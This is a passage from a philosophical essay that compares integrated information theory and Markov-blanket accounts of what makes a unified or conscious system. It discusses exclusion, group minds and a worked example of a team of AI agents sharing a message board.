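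IIT 3.0 needs a distance between any two states of a system. For on/off units, it counts how many units differ. But when units can take many values, there are several ways to measure the distance. Between the two-unit states (0, 0) and (3, 4), it is 7 if we add the differences, 5 in a straight line, and 4 if only the largest difference counts. The theory gives no reason to prefer one of these. IIT 4.0 removes this problem because its formulas use only the probabilities of states. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, say that IIT 4.0's measure of intrinsic information is the only one that satisfies the postulates of existence, intrinsicality and information. McQueen and Tsuchiya's rule for composition still has the problem because it uses the older Φ.

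IIT also gives equal weight to every possible state, which is impossible for a quantity with no limits. The voltage across a neuron's membrane, for example, has no precise maximum. Sorting voltages into a finite number of levels helps, but the score may then depend on the number of levels. The swapping pair AB has φs = 2 when each unit has two levels. With 1,000 levels, φs is 2 log₂ 1,000, or about 20, and with a million it is about 40. Noise would limit this growth in a real circuit, but Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the values always stay bounded.

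Tononi and Boly avoid the growth by allowing each unit only two states from the point of view of its complex. Under the theory, the voltages that count as "on" are set by whichever division gives the highest φs. But a continuous voltage can be divided at infinitely many places, so φs might approach a limit without reaching it, and then no division would give the highest value.

The most serious problem is that some descriptions of a system have memory, meaning that its past states help predict its next state even when its present state is known. Suppose that a lamp flashes for one second in every three. If it is off now, it may or may not be on in the next second, but if it was also off a second ago, it will certainly be on. The lamp therefore has memory when it is described only as on or off, but not when it is described by the position of the three-step timer inside it. IIT requires comparing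 every such description, and Barrett and Mediano point out that a single one with memory is enough to leave Φ undefined.

For the lamp there is an easy repair. It is off in two of the timer's three positions, and giving these equal weight makes the probability that an unlit lamp comes on next 1/2. Barrett and Mediano describe a case where this doesn't work. A variable moves up or down by one at each step, with equal probability, and an observer records only whether it is above some threshold. If it is one step above, it has a 1/2 chance of staying above, and if it is any higher, it is certain to. The overall probability therefore depends on where it is likely to be. If it is equally likely to be at any of the first *n* positions above the threshold, the probability of staying above is

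1 − 1/(2n),

which is 0.5 for one position, 0.95 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred. Nothing about the variable picks out a value of *n*. Letting *n* grow forever gives a probability of 1, which would mean that the variable never drops below the threshold, when in fact it does so again and again.

Brain activity has memory at many levels, from electrical recordings at the scalp to the flow of ions through a single channel. Barrett and colleagues conclude that IIT 4.0 still produces no output for a brain.

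Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, suggested that considering whole future histories instead of only the next state might help. Barrett and colleagues reply that IIT also requires working out how one part of a system will change when the state of another part is unknown. Giving equal weight to the other part's present states isn't enough, because in a system with memory that part's past matters too. There is also a quantum version of IIT, which would be closer to fundamental physics, but quantum systems generally have memory too when the description leaves out some of what they interact with.

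A better reply uses two assumptions that Tononi and Boly state openly. Finitism says that everything consists of a finite number of units, and atomism says that there are smallest units, which update in discrete steps. Tononi and Boly say the theory needs both assumptions to define minima and maxima. If both are true and the smallest units have no memory, no variable can drift without limit. We can then derive the probabilities for every coarser description from the smallest units, just as the lamp's probabilities come from its timer.

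This would answer Barrett and Mediano, but it makes the rule depend on an unproven claim about physics. The most successful physical theories describe fields that vary continuously in space and time. Barrett and colleagues accept that space and time might be discrete at the smallest scale, but IIT doesn't derive its units from any such physics. Mørch (2018) notes in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?* that there is no straightforward answer to whether an isolated electron is conscious, since physicists now think of particles as disturbances in continuous fields. One proposal for extending IIT to fields gives a lone electron some integrated information, but another might not.

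### What counts as a unit

Even in a finite world, one can describe a brain as particles, molecules, neurons or groups of neurons. IIT uses whichever level of description, or grain, has the highest φs, and Hoel and colleagues argued in 2016 that this isn't always the finest one.

A system can have higher φs at a coarser grain than at a finer one. Suppose six switches are in two groups of three, and all of them are on. At each step, every switch copies the majority of the other group with probability 0.8 and otherwise does the opposite. If noise replaces the signals from one switch, the other two in its group still make a majority, so nothing changes. At the level of single switches, every set therefore has φs = 0.

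Now treat each group as one large unit, which is on when most of its switches are on. Each large unit copies the other with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. Cutting the connections between them lowers the probability of the expected next state from 0.896², or 0.803, to 0.25. The score is

φs = 0.803 × log₂(0.803 / 0.25) ≈ 1.35.

So there is no system of switches, but there is a system of two groups.

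IIT's current rules rule out this result, however. *Intrinsic Units* (2024), by Marshall and other members of Tononi's research group, restricts what can serve as a unit. As Tononi and Boly explain, a large unit must be integrated, because otherwise one could "build something out of nothing". It must also be more integrated than any combination of its parts. The three switches in a group don't influence each other, so the group isn't integrated and can't serve as a unit, which means the two groups can't form a system of two units.

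The restriction is sensible, but it shows that maximising φs determines the grain only with further rules about which grains to compare. Scientists who accept the same version of IIT should reach the same boundary, which is an advantage over Markov blankets. But the rules have changed several times, and the boundary may depend on which version a scientist accepts.

According to Tononi and Boly, a grain or grouping that falls short of the maximum probably still corresponds to a natural level of organisation if its φs is higher than that of most sets that overlap it. They think the human body, the heart and the liver are likely examples. This would give ordinary objects a place in the theory, although only as things that exist for someone else. Such sets would make a poor rule for composition, even though they would restore the bodies that exclusion removes, because "higher than most" is vague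 and any exact proportion would be arbitrary.

### Mørch's coarse-graining problem

According to IIT, whatever happens below the winning grain makes no difference to the experience, which is also a problem for anyone who thinks that the smaller parts matter. If a brain's integrated information peaks at the level of neurons, a silicon brain that works identically at that level has exactly the same experience.

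Mørch shows that this conflicts with Russellian panpsychism, the view that physics describes only how things relate to each other, and that consciousness is what they are like in themselves. On this view, how a thing tends to behave depends on its experiential nature together with the laws of physics. But a silicon brain and a carbon brain behave differently at small scales, even when they have the same experience. Exclusion prevents a Russellian panpsychist from explaining this by saying that silicon and carbon atoms have different tiny experiences of their own, because the atoms belong to a larger conscious system. Nothing experiential is then left to explain the difference.

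Mørch proposes to reconcile IIT with Russellian panpsychism by modifying either exclusion or the principle that selects the grain. Someone who rejects Russellian panpsychism can ignore the problem, since it isn't an inconsistency within IIT. But it shows how much IIT leaves out when it is used to say what exists. The two brains are made of different things, but according to IIT those things don't exist in their own right.

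### Surroundings and ties

A candidate's score also depends on how the theory treats the units outside the candidate. Marshall and colleagues hold all of them fixed in their present state. Suppose A and B swap values when a third unit, C, is on, and take random values when C is off. C only sends signals, so it can never belong to the system, but its state determines AB's score, which is 2 when C is on and 0 when C is off. If we averaged over C's possible states instead, AB would get the same score in both cases, somewhere between 0 and 2.

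Fixing the outside units is part of the theory rather than the modeller's choice, so it doesn't make the boundary subjective. But whether AB is a system then depends on something beyond its boundary. Exclusion has the same effect, because an overlapping system with more integrated information can rule out AB. In later work, Mørch argued that this dependence contradicts the axiom that experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues disagree, because they take the axiom to mean only that an experience doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view. On that reading, things outside a system can affect whether it is conscious, just as they can affect its temperature.

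Ties are harder to deal with. Suppose three identical units, A, B and C, all influence each other equally, and each pair scores higher than all three together. The pairs AB, BC and AC then tie and overlap. Marshall and colleagues say that tied systems exclude each other, because none of them is definite, and that the search then continues without them. As worded, this could make the set of three a complex even though each pair scores higher, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that what exists is what exists the most. If AB's score rose by any amount, AB would become a complex and C would be left out of it.

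Exact ties are probably rare in brains, where no two neurons are exactly alike, but a rule for composition also has to cover things made of identical parts, such as crystals, where ties may be common.

### A rule that nobody can apply

Exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about a dozen units because there are many candidates and each must be cut in every possible way. Twelve units can be divided into groups in about 4.2 million ways and twenty units in about 52 trillion, not counting the different directions of the cuts.

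Searching through grains is far harder. A pair of on/off switches followed over three steps has 64 possible histories, and there are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) ways to sort these into "on" and "off" for a larger unit. The experiments are also infeasible. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and putting them into every combination of on and off would take 2³⁰² trials, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Knowing how each neuron responds to its own inputs would make most of the trials unnecessary, but the search through the cuts would still be needed.

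None of this shows that the rule is false. Barrett and Mediano accept that a physical system might have a definite maximum even if no observer could ever calculate it. That could satisfy a philosopher who wants only a sharp fact about composition. Mathematicians can sometimes replace the search with a proof, as Mayeux did for rings of exclusive-or units.

But a rule must also get the clear cases right, and nobody can check whether IIT's rule does. If IIT implied that a person's brain contains four separate systems, or that the largest system in a room is the air conditioning, we could not find out.

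Researchers have developed simpler measures for real data, but Barrett and colleagues object to calling them approximations, because an approximation comes with a limit on its error. For example, physicists can use Einstein's theory to calculate the error in a rocket's path predicted by Newton's laws. The simpler measures are proxies, much as a country's economic output is a proxy for its standard of living. They share some features with integrated information, but no formula links them to it in a real brain. When researchers change a model's settings, one measure often rises while another falls. Such a measure can help a doctor judge whether a patient is conscious, but it can't show which of two overlapping groups of neurons has the higher φs.

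### Evidence for exclusion

Nobody can measure φs in a brain, so the case for using it to draw boundaries depends on the evidence for the theory as a whole, especially for exclusion.

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, argues that the theory's key principle, "information exclusion," has no support. According to this principle, which is different from the exclusion postulate despite the similar name, an experience is conscious because it rules out a great many alternatives. In Tononi's example of a dark room, a light sensor rules out only a bright room, while a person also rules out a room full of blue elephants and everything else they could have seen. Cerullo doesn't share the intuition that ruling out possibilities generates consciousness, and finds no further argument for it in Tononi's work.

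Cerullo also invents a rival theory, in which consciousness is information that circulates in feedback loops. The amount of consciousness is the circulation in the whole minus the circulation in its parts. Like IIT, this theory implies that the cerebellum is unconscious and that cutting the connection between the brain's hemispheres produces two conscious systems. Cerullo concludes that IIT's success in explaining these facts is trivial. That seems too strong, because the rival is almost a version of IIT, having copied its comparison between a whole and its parts. But it shows that the same facts could support a different quantity, which might put the boundaries somewhere else.

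Cerullo's separate objection to the exclusion axiom is more damaging to a theory of boundaries. He calls the axiom "an untestable assertion" because nobody could know whether they were part of another conscious being.

The best empirical argument for exclusion comes from unconsciousness. Mørch points out that a brain in deep sleep or under anaesthesia still has some integrated information, although the person seems to have no experience. Exclusion can explain this because, when the whole has less integrated information than some of its parts, the large conscious system is replaced by many small ones. But Mørch also mentions that the person may have a dim experience they can't remember or report, an explanation that doesn't need exclusion.

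*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025), the largest test of IIT so far, compared it with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex in a central role. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure, and neutral teams collected the data. The researchers used scanners, magnetic sensors or implanted electrodes to record brain activity in 256 people while the participants looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

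IIT places the conscious system mainly at the back of the brain. As it predicted, activity there reflected the kind of thing people were seeing for about as long as it was visible to them. But information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face was still visible. IIT also predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised throughout the experience, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. They regard this as the most direct challenge to the theory, while noting that only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas. IIT's supporters replied that the analysis included many recording sites that probably don't contribute to consciousness. The results also challenged global workspace theory, because the prefrontal cortex did not show the expected burst of activity when an image disappeared.

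The study tested where and when conscious activity occurs. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that its supporters could keep the core and revise their claims about the brain. Barrett and colleagues add that the study didn't measure integrated information, even indirectly. The study never compared overlapping candidates, so its results are not evidence for or against exclusion.

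Critics of IIT had already made a similar complaint. The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 experts signed a 2023 open letter calling IIT pseudoscience and saying that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. The critics made their case at greater length in a 2025 commentary. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues reply in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025) that IIT explains consciousness in testable terms. They see the accusation as a sign of crisis in the dominant view that consciousness is a matter of the functions or computations a system performs.

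Both sides are partly right. IIT can be tested, because it made predictions about synchrony and one of them failed. But those predictions depend on assumptions about the brain as well as on IIT's formulas, and the psychologist Joel Snyder, one of the critics, says other theories could have led to the same predictions. The charge of being untestable fits the exclusion postulate much better than it fits IIT as a whole.

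Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a plan to compare the same two theories in mice and non-human primates. Another group, INTREPID, is testing a more distinctive claim of IIT, that neurons contribute to an experience even when they are silent, as long as they could have fired. If this is right, switching off neurons that were already silent should change what a person experiences. The test is imperfect because neurons that seem inactive still fire occasionally. A version of IIT without exclusion would also make the same prediction, so even a clear success would not show that only one of several overlapping candidate systems in a brain is conscious.

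## Whether one unified system can contain others

The two theories contradict each other most directly on exclusion, which no experiment has yet tested. On Friston's theory, a cell in a squid's body is a system and so is the squid. On IIT, when candidate systems share units, only one of them can qualify. IIT also holds that the other candidates don't truly exist, so the cell and the squid can't both be real systems with one inside the other. This conflict remains even if blankets are taken to mark what lasts and maxima to mark what is conscious.

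### Levels of blankets

*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) describes Markov blankets nested from cells to societies, and *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise puts a larger blanket around an organism's cells. The conditional independence that defines a blanket holds or fails at each level separately, so it is no reason to rank the organism above the cell.

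Free energy doesn't rank them either. Sims (2020), in *How to count biological minds*, treats it as additive, so an organism's free energy is the sum of its parts' free energy. In IIT, φs can peak at one level because adding a unit to a system sometimes lowers φs. A sum gives no similar reason to single out one level.

Sims uses Kirchhoff and colleagues' distinction between mere active inference and autonomous active inference to decide which Markov blankets belong to minds. Cells, tissues and organs have blankets, but Sims doesn't count them as minds because they depend too heavily on the rest of the body. This test rules out many levels, but several could still pass it at once.

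Sims thinks one mind contains others in the partnership between the Hawaiian bobtail squid and the glowing bacteria that live in an organ on its body. The squid hunts at night, and the glow matches the light of the moon and stars, so the squid casts no shadow for predators below to see. The bacteria get food and shelter. They glow only when crowded together, and in the wild they don't reach that density outside the squid. Each partner uses the other to keep itself going, unlike a spider and its web, where the use goes only one way. Together they can also produce a controlled glow, which neither can do alone. Sims takes this ability as evidence that the pair is itself a mind, while the squid and the bacteria remain minds too.

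A group's ability to do something its members can't do alone is weak evidence that the group has a mind of its own. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift, but we don't conclude that the pair has a mind. Sims requires more, including a long partnership and an ability that the parts' own properties can't explain. But the properties of the squid and its bacteria seem to explain the glow quite well. The bacteria make light when crowded, and the squid dims it by moving its ink sac or withholding oxygen.

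The squid also expels up to 95% of the bacteria every dawn, and the rest multiply during the day. Sims avoids saying that a new mind appears each night by saying that the pair is less of an individual by day, just as a sleeping person may be less of one. Treating unity as a matter of degree is reasonable, but it leaves no sharp line between a pair of minds and a single larger one.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) replaces the single blanket around an organism with many "nested, partially overlapping blankets", each linked to a process that helps keep the organism alive, such as metabolism or sensing. Two overlapping processes can share molecules without either containing the other, so the blankets needn't form a series of levels from which one could choose.

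López-Díaz and Gershenson count one of these blankets as a real boundary only if the process inside it senses and controls things and helps maintain the processes that maintain it. They first identify the self-maintaining organism, then look for its blankets. They leave open how the blankets of the components relate to the agency of the whole organism, so their account doesn't select a privileged level either.

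### The case against group minds

The idea that systems exist at every level is harder to accept when the systems are conscious. William James imagined giving twelve men one word each of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Tononi and Koch (2015) use this example in *Consciousness* to introduce a problem for panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious. If everything is conscious, it is hard to explain why two people in conversation don't form a third mind, or why the United States doesn't have a mind of its own.

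Exclusion rules out both, because people talking to each other have far less integrated information together than any of their brains has alone. Tononi and Koch illustrate this with a network of five small groups of units. Each group scores 0.19 on the older version of Φ and the whole network scores 0.03, so each group is a unified system but the whole network is not.

About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if these fibres gradually carried less traffic, one mind would suddenly split into two when the whole brain's integrated information fell below that of each half. They also imagine a future device that connects two people's brains more and more closely. Once the pair's integrated information exceeded that of either brain, they predict, both people's minds would disappear and a single "Über-mind" would replace them.

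The following example uses invented numbers to show how the switch works when Anna and Ben use such a device. The last column applies IIT 4.0's search, which takes the highest score first.

| Situation | Anna's φs | Ben's φs | Pair's φs | Conscious systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 10 | 8 | 0.1 | Anna and Ben |
| Strong link | 10 | 8 | 9 | Anna and Ben |
| Slightly stronger link | 10 | 8 | 9.99 | Anna and Ben |
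| Stronger by a hair | 10 | 8 | 10.01 | The pair only |
| Strong link, Anna drowsy | 8.9 | 8 | 9 | The pair only |

When the pair's score rises by 0.02 between the third and fourth rows, two minds become one. Anna and Ben might keep talking exactly as before, each claiming to be conscious.

In the second row, the strong link gives the pair a higher score than Ben, but Ben is still conscious because Anna's score of 10 is higher still and rules out the pair. In the last row, Anna's score drops to 8.9, so the pair has the highest score and Ben no longer has a separate mind, even though his own score hasn't changed.

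### One more vote

Schwitzgebel (2016) argues in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that if materialism is true, some groups of people are probably conscious. Materialists usually consider a rabbit conscious because of how its brain processes information and guides its behaviour. A large country also processes information, monitors itself and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel has objected to exclusion since 2012, when Tononi began to use it to deny that such groups are conscious.

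One of these objections concerns an election in which millions of people vote on a long list of measures, and each extra vote makes the electorate slightly more integrated. The vote that finally made the electorate score higher than any single voter would end the consciousness of everyone who voted, even though they would all still walk home and talk about the result.

The example doesn't fit IIT as it stands, because votes affect the count but the count doesn't affect the voters, and a system with influence in only one direction has no integrated information. A small change would fix this: if voters watch a running total and change their minds in response, influence runs both ways. A real electorate would probably still have far less integrated information than a brain. Even so, Tononi and Koch can't dismiss the principle behind the example, since they accept the same result for two people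 with linked brains.

Another case, from the philosopher Ned Block, is less damaging to IIT than it looks. A tiny conscious creature enters someone's brain and does the job of one neuron, and it seems absurd that this could make the person unconscious. If the brain has more integrated information than the creature, the creature loses its consciousness and the person keeps theirs. If the creature has more, IIT's search sets the creature aside and continues with the other neurons, which could form a complex almost as large as before. Tononi and Koch also allow some nesting, saying that a mitochondrion could be a complex inside a neuron if the two don't overlap causally at the relevant scales. They don't explain what counts as causal overlap, and a defender of group minds could ask why people in a nation don't qualify for the same exception.

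Schwitzgebel also questions the reasons for exclusion. Tononi appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more entities than necessary, but it is unclear when a whole is unnecessary. Few people would deny that a hydrogen atom exists because they already count its proton and electron. Tononi also cannot rely much on the feeling that a conversation has no experience, since IIT attributes a little experience to a circuit made of a light sensor and a memory element.

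### The placement argument

Fallon and Blackmon (2021) argue in *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution* that exclusion makes a system's consciousness depend on how overlapping systems score for integrated information. Suppose that three logic gates, A, B and C, form a complex. The pair AB is part of it, so exclusion implies that AB isn't conscious. Now suppose that an exact copy of AB is connected to simple, independent units that send it the same signals that AB receives. If nothing that overlaps the copy scores higher, the copy is conscious and AB isn't, even though the two pairs are physically identical and go through the same states. A system can therefore stop being a complex, even if it doesn't change, because an overlapping system's score rises.

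Philosophers usually call a property intrinsic when any perfect copy of a thing must share it. If the placement argument is right, consciousness is not intrinsic in this sense, even if it still exists for whoever has it, as IIT's axiom requires. Barrett and colleagues' comparison with temperature doesn't remove the difficulty, because a cold room changes the temperature of a cup of tea by changing the tea, whereas the two pairs of gates are the same inside.

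IIT's supporters could reply that AB doesn't exist, so there is no unconscious twin. Fallon and Blackmon think this reply creates a dilemma for IIT's claim that existence requires causal power. If a thing must have something else to interact with, the universe doesn't exist, because there is nothing outside it. If the thing only has to be such that it would interact given the chance, AB exists. Supporters could try to avoid the dilemma by counting a thing's causal power over itself. But the universe can't have the maximum amount of this power, since it would then be conscious and exclude every person in it from being conscious. If a smaller amount is enough for existence, AB seems to qualify too.

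How much this matters depends on what exclusion is supposed to determine. Whether we count something as an object often depends on its surroundings. Most of a rock doesn't count as a second rock, but it would count as a rock if someone chipped off the rest. A rule for unity could work the same way without any mystery, because the large piece exists whether or not the rest is attached. It is much harder to believe that what is attached to A and B determines whether they make up anything at all, or whether anyone is in pain.

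### An alternative that looks at the members' thoughts

*How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* (Kammerer, 2015) proposes a principle against nesting that is narrower than exclusion. Roughly, a whole lacks a conscious state if it meets the usual requirements for that state only because some of its members consciously think about the whole. For the principle to apply, the members must need these thoughts to do their jobs, and the whole must need those jobs done to meet the requirements.

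The United States fails this test because its complex behaviour depends on citizens who think about what the country is and should do. Block's creature does not rule out consciousness in the system containing it, since an ordinary neuron could do its job. Schwitzgebel imagined aliens that act like people but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Under the principle, such an alien can be conscious even if its insects are too, because the insects have no thoughts about the alien.

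Kammerer's reason is that we shouldn't credit something with a mind when other minds already explain what it does. For example, nobody thinks a puppet is conscious, because the puppeteer's thoughts explain its movements.

Schwitzgebel replies that the principle still allows conscious groups whose members know nothing about the group. It may even allow a conscious United States, if the conscious entity includes people's computers and other belongings and isn't quite what citizens think of as their country.

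The reply also describes a case where consciousness flickers. Leo helps a conscious group to see by managing video from an ocean trench. On Monday he has never heard of the group, and on Tuesday he learns about it but works as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he thinks the group needs him. On Thursday he feels better. If his thought about the group counts as necessary on Wednesday, the group stops seeing the trench that day and starts again on Thursday, although the video processing never changes. Kammerer could set a stricter standard for "necessary", but one can break any job down into steps too simple to need conscious thought, so a strict enough standard might never be met.

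Schwitzgebel's last worry is that the puppet argument would also count against human minds. We could in principle explain what a person does in terms of their cells, but this doesn't show that people have no minds. Group explanations can also be simpler. For example, an army lands at a particular beach because that beach offers the clearest route to the capital. Explaining the landing by every soldier's motives would take far longer.

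Kammerer's principle fits the clear cases better than exclusion does. Under it, no voter loses consciousness because of a comparison of scores. But "necessary" has no exact measure, and the principle applies only to wholes with conscious members, so it could not serve as a general rule for when parts form a system.

### Whether groups are integrated enough

Even without exclusion, groups might have too little integrated information to matter. The philosopher Christian List takes this view. In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer sets out List's three reasons and disputes each.

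List's first reason is that companies and states consist of departments that work mostly on their own. Kramer answers that this varies with the group. A public relations office may not care what human resources is doing, but a football team can't move the ball up the field unless its players respond to each other.

List's second reason is that a board of directors could replace one member with a random process and work much as before. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose nine directors decide by majority and each is equally likely to vote either way. Replacing one of them with a coin changes the outcome only if the other eight split evenly and the coin disagrees with the missing director, which happens about 14% of the time. Kramer's counterexample is a doubles pair in tennis. If one player moved at random, the other would have to cover the whole court.

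List also argues that most of a group's information processing takes place inside individual heads. Kramer points to long-term couples who rely on each other to remember different things, and to brainstorming sessions in which several people's ideas combine. Kramer holds that only information relevant to the group's task counts. A platoon might therefore have a single experience of a battle that draws on what all its soldiers see and hear, and a company might be conscious only during working hours.

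These examples show that some groups are more integrated than List suggests. But IIT doesn't restrict its measure to information relevant to a task. It measures integration at the weakest cut through the whole system, and the cut between two tennis players severs very little compared with a cut through either brain. Each player would therefore have far more integrated information than the pair, and exclusion would rule out the pair as a conscious system. Kramer's case thus requires rejecting exclusion, which Kramer does on the grounds that a definite experience in one subject doesn't prevent a different definite experience in another, just as several people can watch the same scene. Without exclusion, Kramer's groups could be conscious, but the examples don't show that they would be more than slightly conscious.

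### A maximum compared with a threshold

Tononi and Koch defend the use of a maximum by noting that many laws of physics have a similar form. For example, physicists can work out the path of a thrown ball by comparing the possible paths and finding the one that satisfies the principle of least action. The analogy supports the idea that nature can follow this kind of rule, but it gives less support to exclusion. The ball takes only one of the possible paths and the others never happen, whereas Anna, Ben and the pair are all present and can be measured.

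A maximum is still less arbitrary than a threshold, because nobody has to choose a number. But a threshold has the advantage that each candidate qualifies on its own score alone, so Anna's drowsiness couldn't end Ben's consciousness unless it also lowered his score.

A rule could also use peaks but allow systems to overlap. It could count a set of units as a system if it scores higher than every set made by adding or removing one unit. In another invented example, the pairs AB and CD each score 5, all four units together score 3, every set of three scores 1, and everything else scores 0. Under exclusion, only AB and CD are systems. Under the peak rule, the set of four is also a system, because it scores higher than every set of three.

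This rule draws boundaries as sharply as exclusion does and doesn't require anyone to choose a number, although someone has to decide to compare sets that differ by one unit. It would also remove near-duplicates, such as a person without one atom, as long as the scores rise steadily towards the full set. We can therefore have sharp boundaries and avoid near-duplicates without banning nesting. Tononi and Koch would need a separate argument for the ban, and without one they would have to accept that any group that forms its own peak is conscious.

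## What each rule says about a group of AI agents

The AI collective from the opening section has three workers, a coordinator, a shared message board, and an interface that connects the board to a user. Its designer chose every connection, so the connections are already known, whereas biologists have to discover a cell's connections by experiment. If either rule can identify a clear boundary in any system, it should be able to do so in this one.

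### Blankets in the message graph

We can look for blankets by drawing a graph with a line between any two parts that exchange information directly. The board is connected to each of the four agents and to the interface, and the interface is also connected to the user. In such a graph, the blanket of a set is everything outside the set that is directly connected to something in the set.

| Inside | Number of such sets | Blanket |
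|---|---|---|
| One or more agents, without the board | 15 | The board |
| The board and one, two or three agents | 14 | The interface and the remaining agents |
| The board and all four agents | 1 | The interface |

The agents interact only through the board, so the board is the blanket of any set of agents. Someone who knows what is on the board learns nothing more about the coordinator's private notes by reading the private notes of two workers. If the set includes the board and all four agents, its blanket is the interface, where most people would draw the team's boundary.

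But these 30 sets include all 26 combinations of two or more parts, and each has a blanket that leaves the user outside. Two workers without the board qualify, just as the whole team does. Preferring small blankets doesn't single out one set either, because 16 of the sets have a one-member blanket.

The graph also describes a single moment, whereas agents remember posts that have since disappeared. Suppose the coordinator picks one of two plans at random and posts its choice, two workers copy it into their notes, and the coordinator then overwrites the post. The board no longer shows the chosen plan, but either worker's notes reveal what the other's contain. The notes therefore share one bit of information that the blanket does not account for, even though the workers never communicated.

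A board that never deletes anything prevents this leak, because its present contents include its history. It also has to keep the messages separate. If two workers each report 0 or 1 with equal probability and the board keeps only the total, then when the total is 1, each report determines the other. This happens half the time, so the average leak is half a bit.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for two agents that take turns sending messages. If the agents' hidden memories start out uncorrelated and an observer records every message, learning one memory would still not change the observer's probabilities for the other. This independence can be lost if the record is less detailed.

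They also prove that any two streams of messages, whatever produced them, could have come from two agents responding to each other. So a complete log of the board doesn't determine how many agents wrote it, and the four agents in the graph are the designer's count. A single program could have posted under several names.

One reason to accept the designer's count is that tracking agents separately can take fewer numbers than tracking them as one system. Suppose two agents have ten possible memory states each, and one of them can send two different messages. By Ehrlich and colleagues' formulas, tracking the pair as one system takes 10 × 10 × 2 − 1 = 199 numbers, while tracking the agents separately takes 10 + (10 × 2) − 2 = 28. Neural networks that Ehrlich and colleagues trained to predict such exchanges learned to track each agent separately. This is good evidence that the division is useful,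 but the preference for fewer numbers comes from outside the theory of blankets, like the preference for simplicity that Beck and Ramstead had to add.

### Whether the team has a collective blanket

To treat several agents as one, De Vries requires more than a blanket: the members must also influence each other only through their own blankets, run faster internally than they interact, and share a steady state.

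This scheme needs some adjustment to fit the team. De Vries builds a group's blanket from its members' outward-facing states, such as the robots' cameras and legs. The agents here have no such states because they read and write only on the board. If the board is inside the team, as the radio channel was for the robots, the user can affect the inside without going through any member. The simplest fix is to count requests arriving at the interface as the team's sensory states and answers leaving it as its active states. This choice is sensible, but someone has to make it before checking the conditions.

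With this repair, the team meets the condition on coupling because one agent can't read another's context (the text its language model is currently working from) and has to wait for the other to post. The team would fail this condition if the designer let workers load each other's contexts directly.

The condition on speed is harder to judge. De Vries needs the difference in speed so that a stable average can stand in for each member's rapid fluctuations. A worker might take fifty steps between two posts, which seems fast enough. But if it spends an hour tracing a fault in a program, its notes grow and its conclusions change rather than fluctuating around an average, so the averaging might fail however rarely it posts.

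Many teams of agents exist for a single task, so it is doubtful that they have a steady state. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of finishing in any given hour and then disbanding. After a day, the chance that it is still working is about 8%, and in the long run the only stable condition is that the team no longer exists. A defender could reply that a steady state only has to last a lifetime, since organisms die too. But a living organism keeps returning to much the same temperature and blood chemistry, whereas a team with one task has to leave its starting condition for good.

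A standing team that takes one request after another comes closer to a steady state. If it waits ten minutes between requests on average and works on each for twenty, it is busy two-thirds of the time, and this proportion can stay the same for months. But the team then has to clear its board between tasks. Never deleting anything from the board stopped the blanket from leaking, but it also makes the board keep growing, so the system never returns to an earlier state and cannot have a steady state.

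One could describe the board only by its number of unfinished assignments, which can settle into a stable pattern. But this number leaves out details of the board, so the leak may return.

A standing team might meet all three conditions well enough to count as an agent, but the coordinator and one worker might too, since they also exchange posts and work. A theory of nested systems can accept both as agents. Failing the conditions would not rule out a team that disbands after one task, because the conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary.

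### Why IIT looks at the hardware

The message graph has feedback throughout, because each agent affects the board and the board affects each agent. If the agents and the board were units in IIT's sense, the team could well have φs above zero. But under IIT, something isn't a unit just because a designer thinks of it as one.

Albantakis and colleagues start from the smallest units an observer can manipulate, so as to leave nothing out. In a data centre, these are parts such as transistors or the logic gates built from them. A message is a pattern in some memory cells, and an agent is a running program whose data can move in memory. IIT also allows larger units, but only if they are themselves integrated, so an agent can be a unit only if the hardware that runs it is integrated.

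IIT differs from computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, for IIT, a conventional computer that simulates feedback and integration does not have the causal powers of the system it simulates. Under IIT, then, simulating a unified system does not make the computer a unified system.

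One could object that starting from hardware units relies on an outside observer's point of view. IIT is supposed to describe what a system is for itself, yet Albantakis and colleagues define causal power "as judged by a conscious observer/manipulator". IIT's supporters can reply that the observer only provides a fine enough starting point, and that the search for the highest φs then identifies the system. This is a fair reply to the worry that the starting point is arbitrary. It is less clear why a pattern that moves through memory shouldn't count as a unit, when the team's behaviour depends on the pattern and not on which memory cells hold it.

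### A computer that breaks into 24 pieces

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a system of four on/off units, P, Q, R and S, with a computer that simulates it perfectly. The computer has 117 such units and a conventional stored-program design.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works:

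1. Data registers, which are small groups of memory units, hold the present state of the four simulated units.
2. Program registers hold the rules that determine which state follows which.
3. A multiplexer, a kind of selector switch, combines the present state with the rules to find the next state.
4. Buffer units store the result until a clock lets the data registers change.

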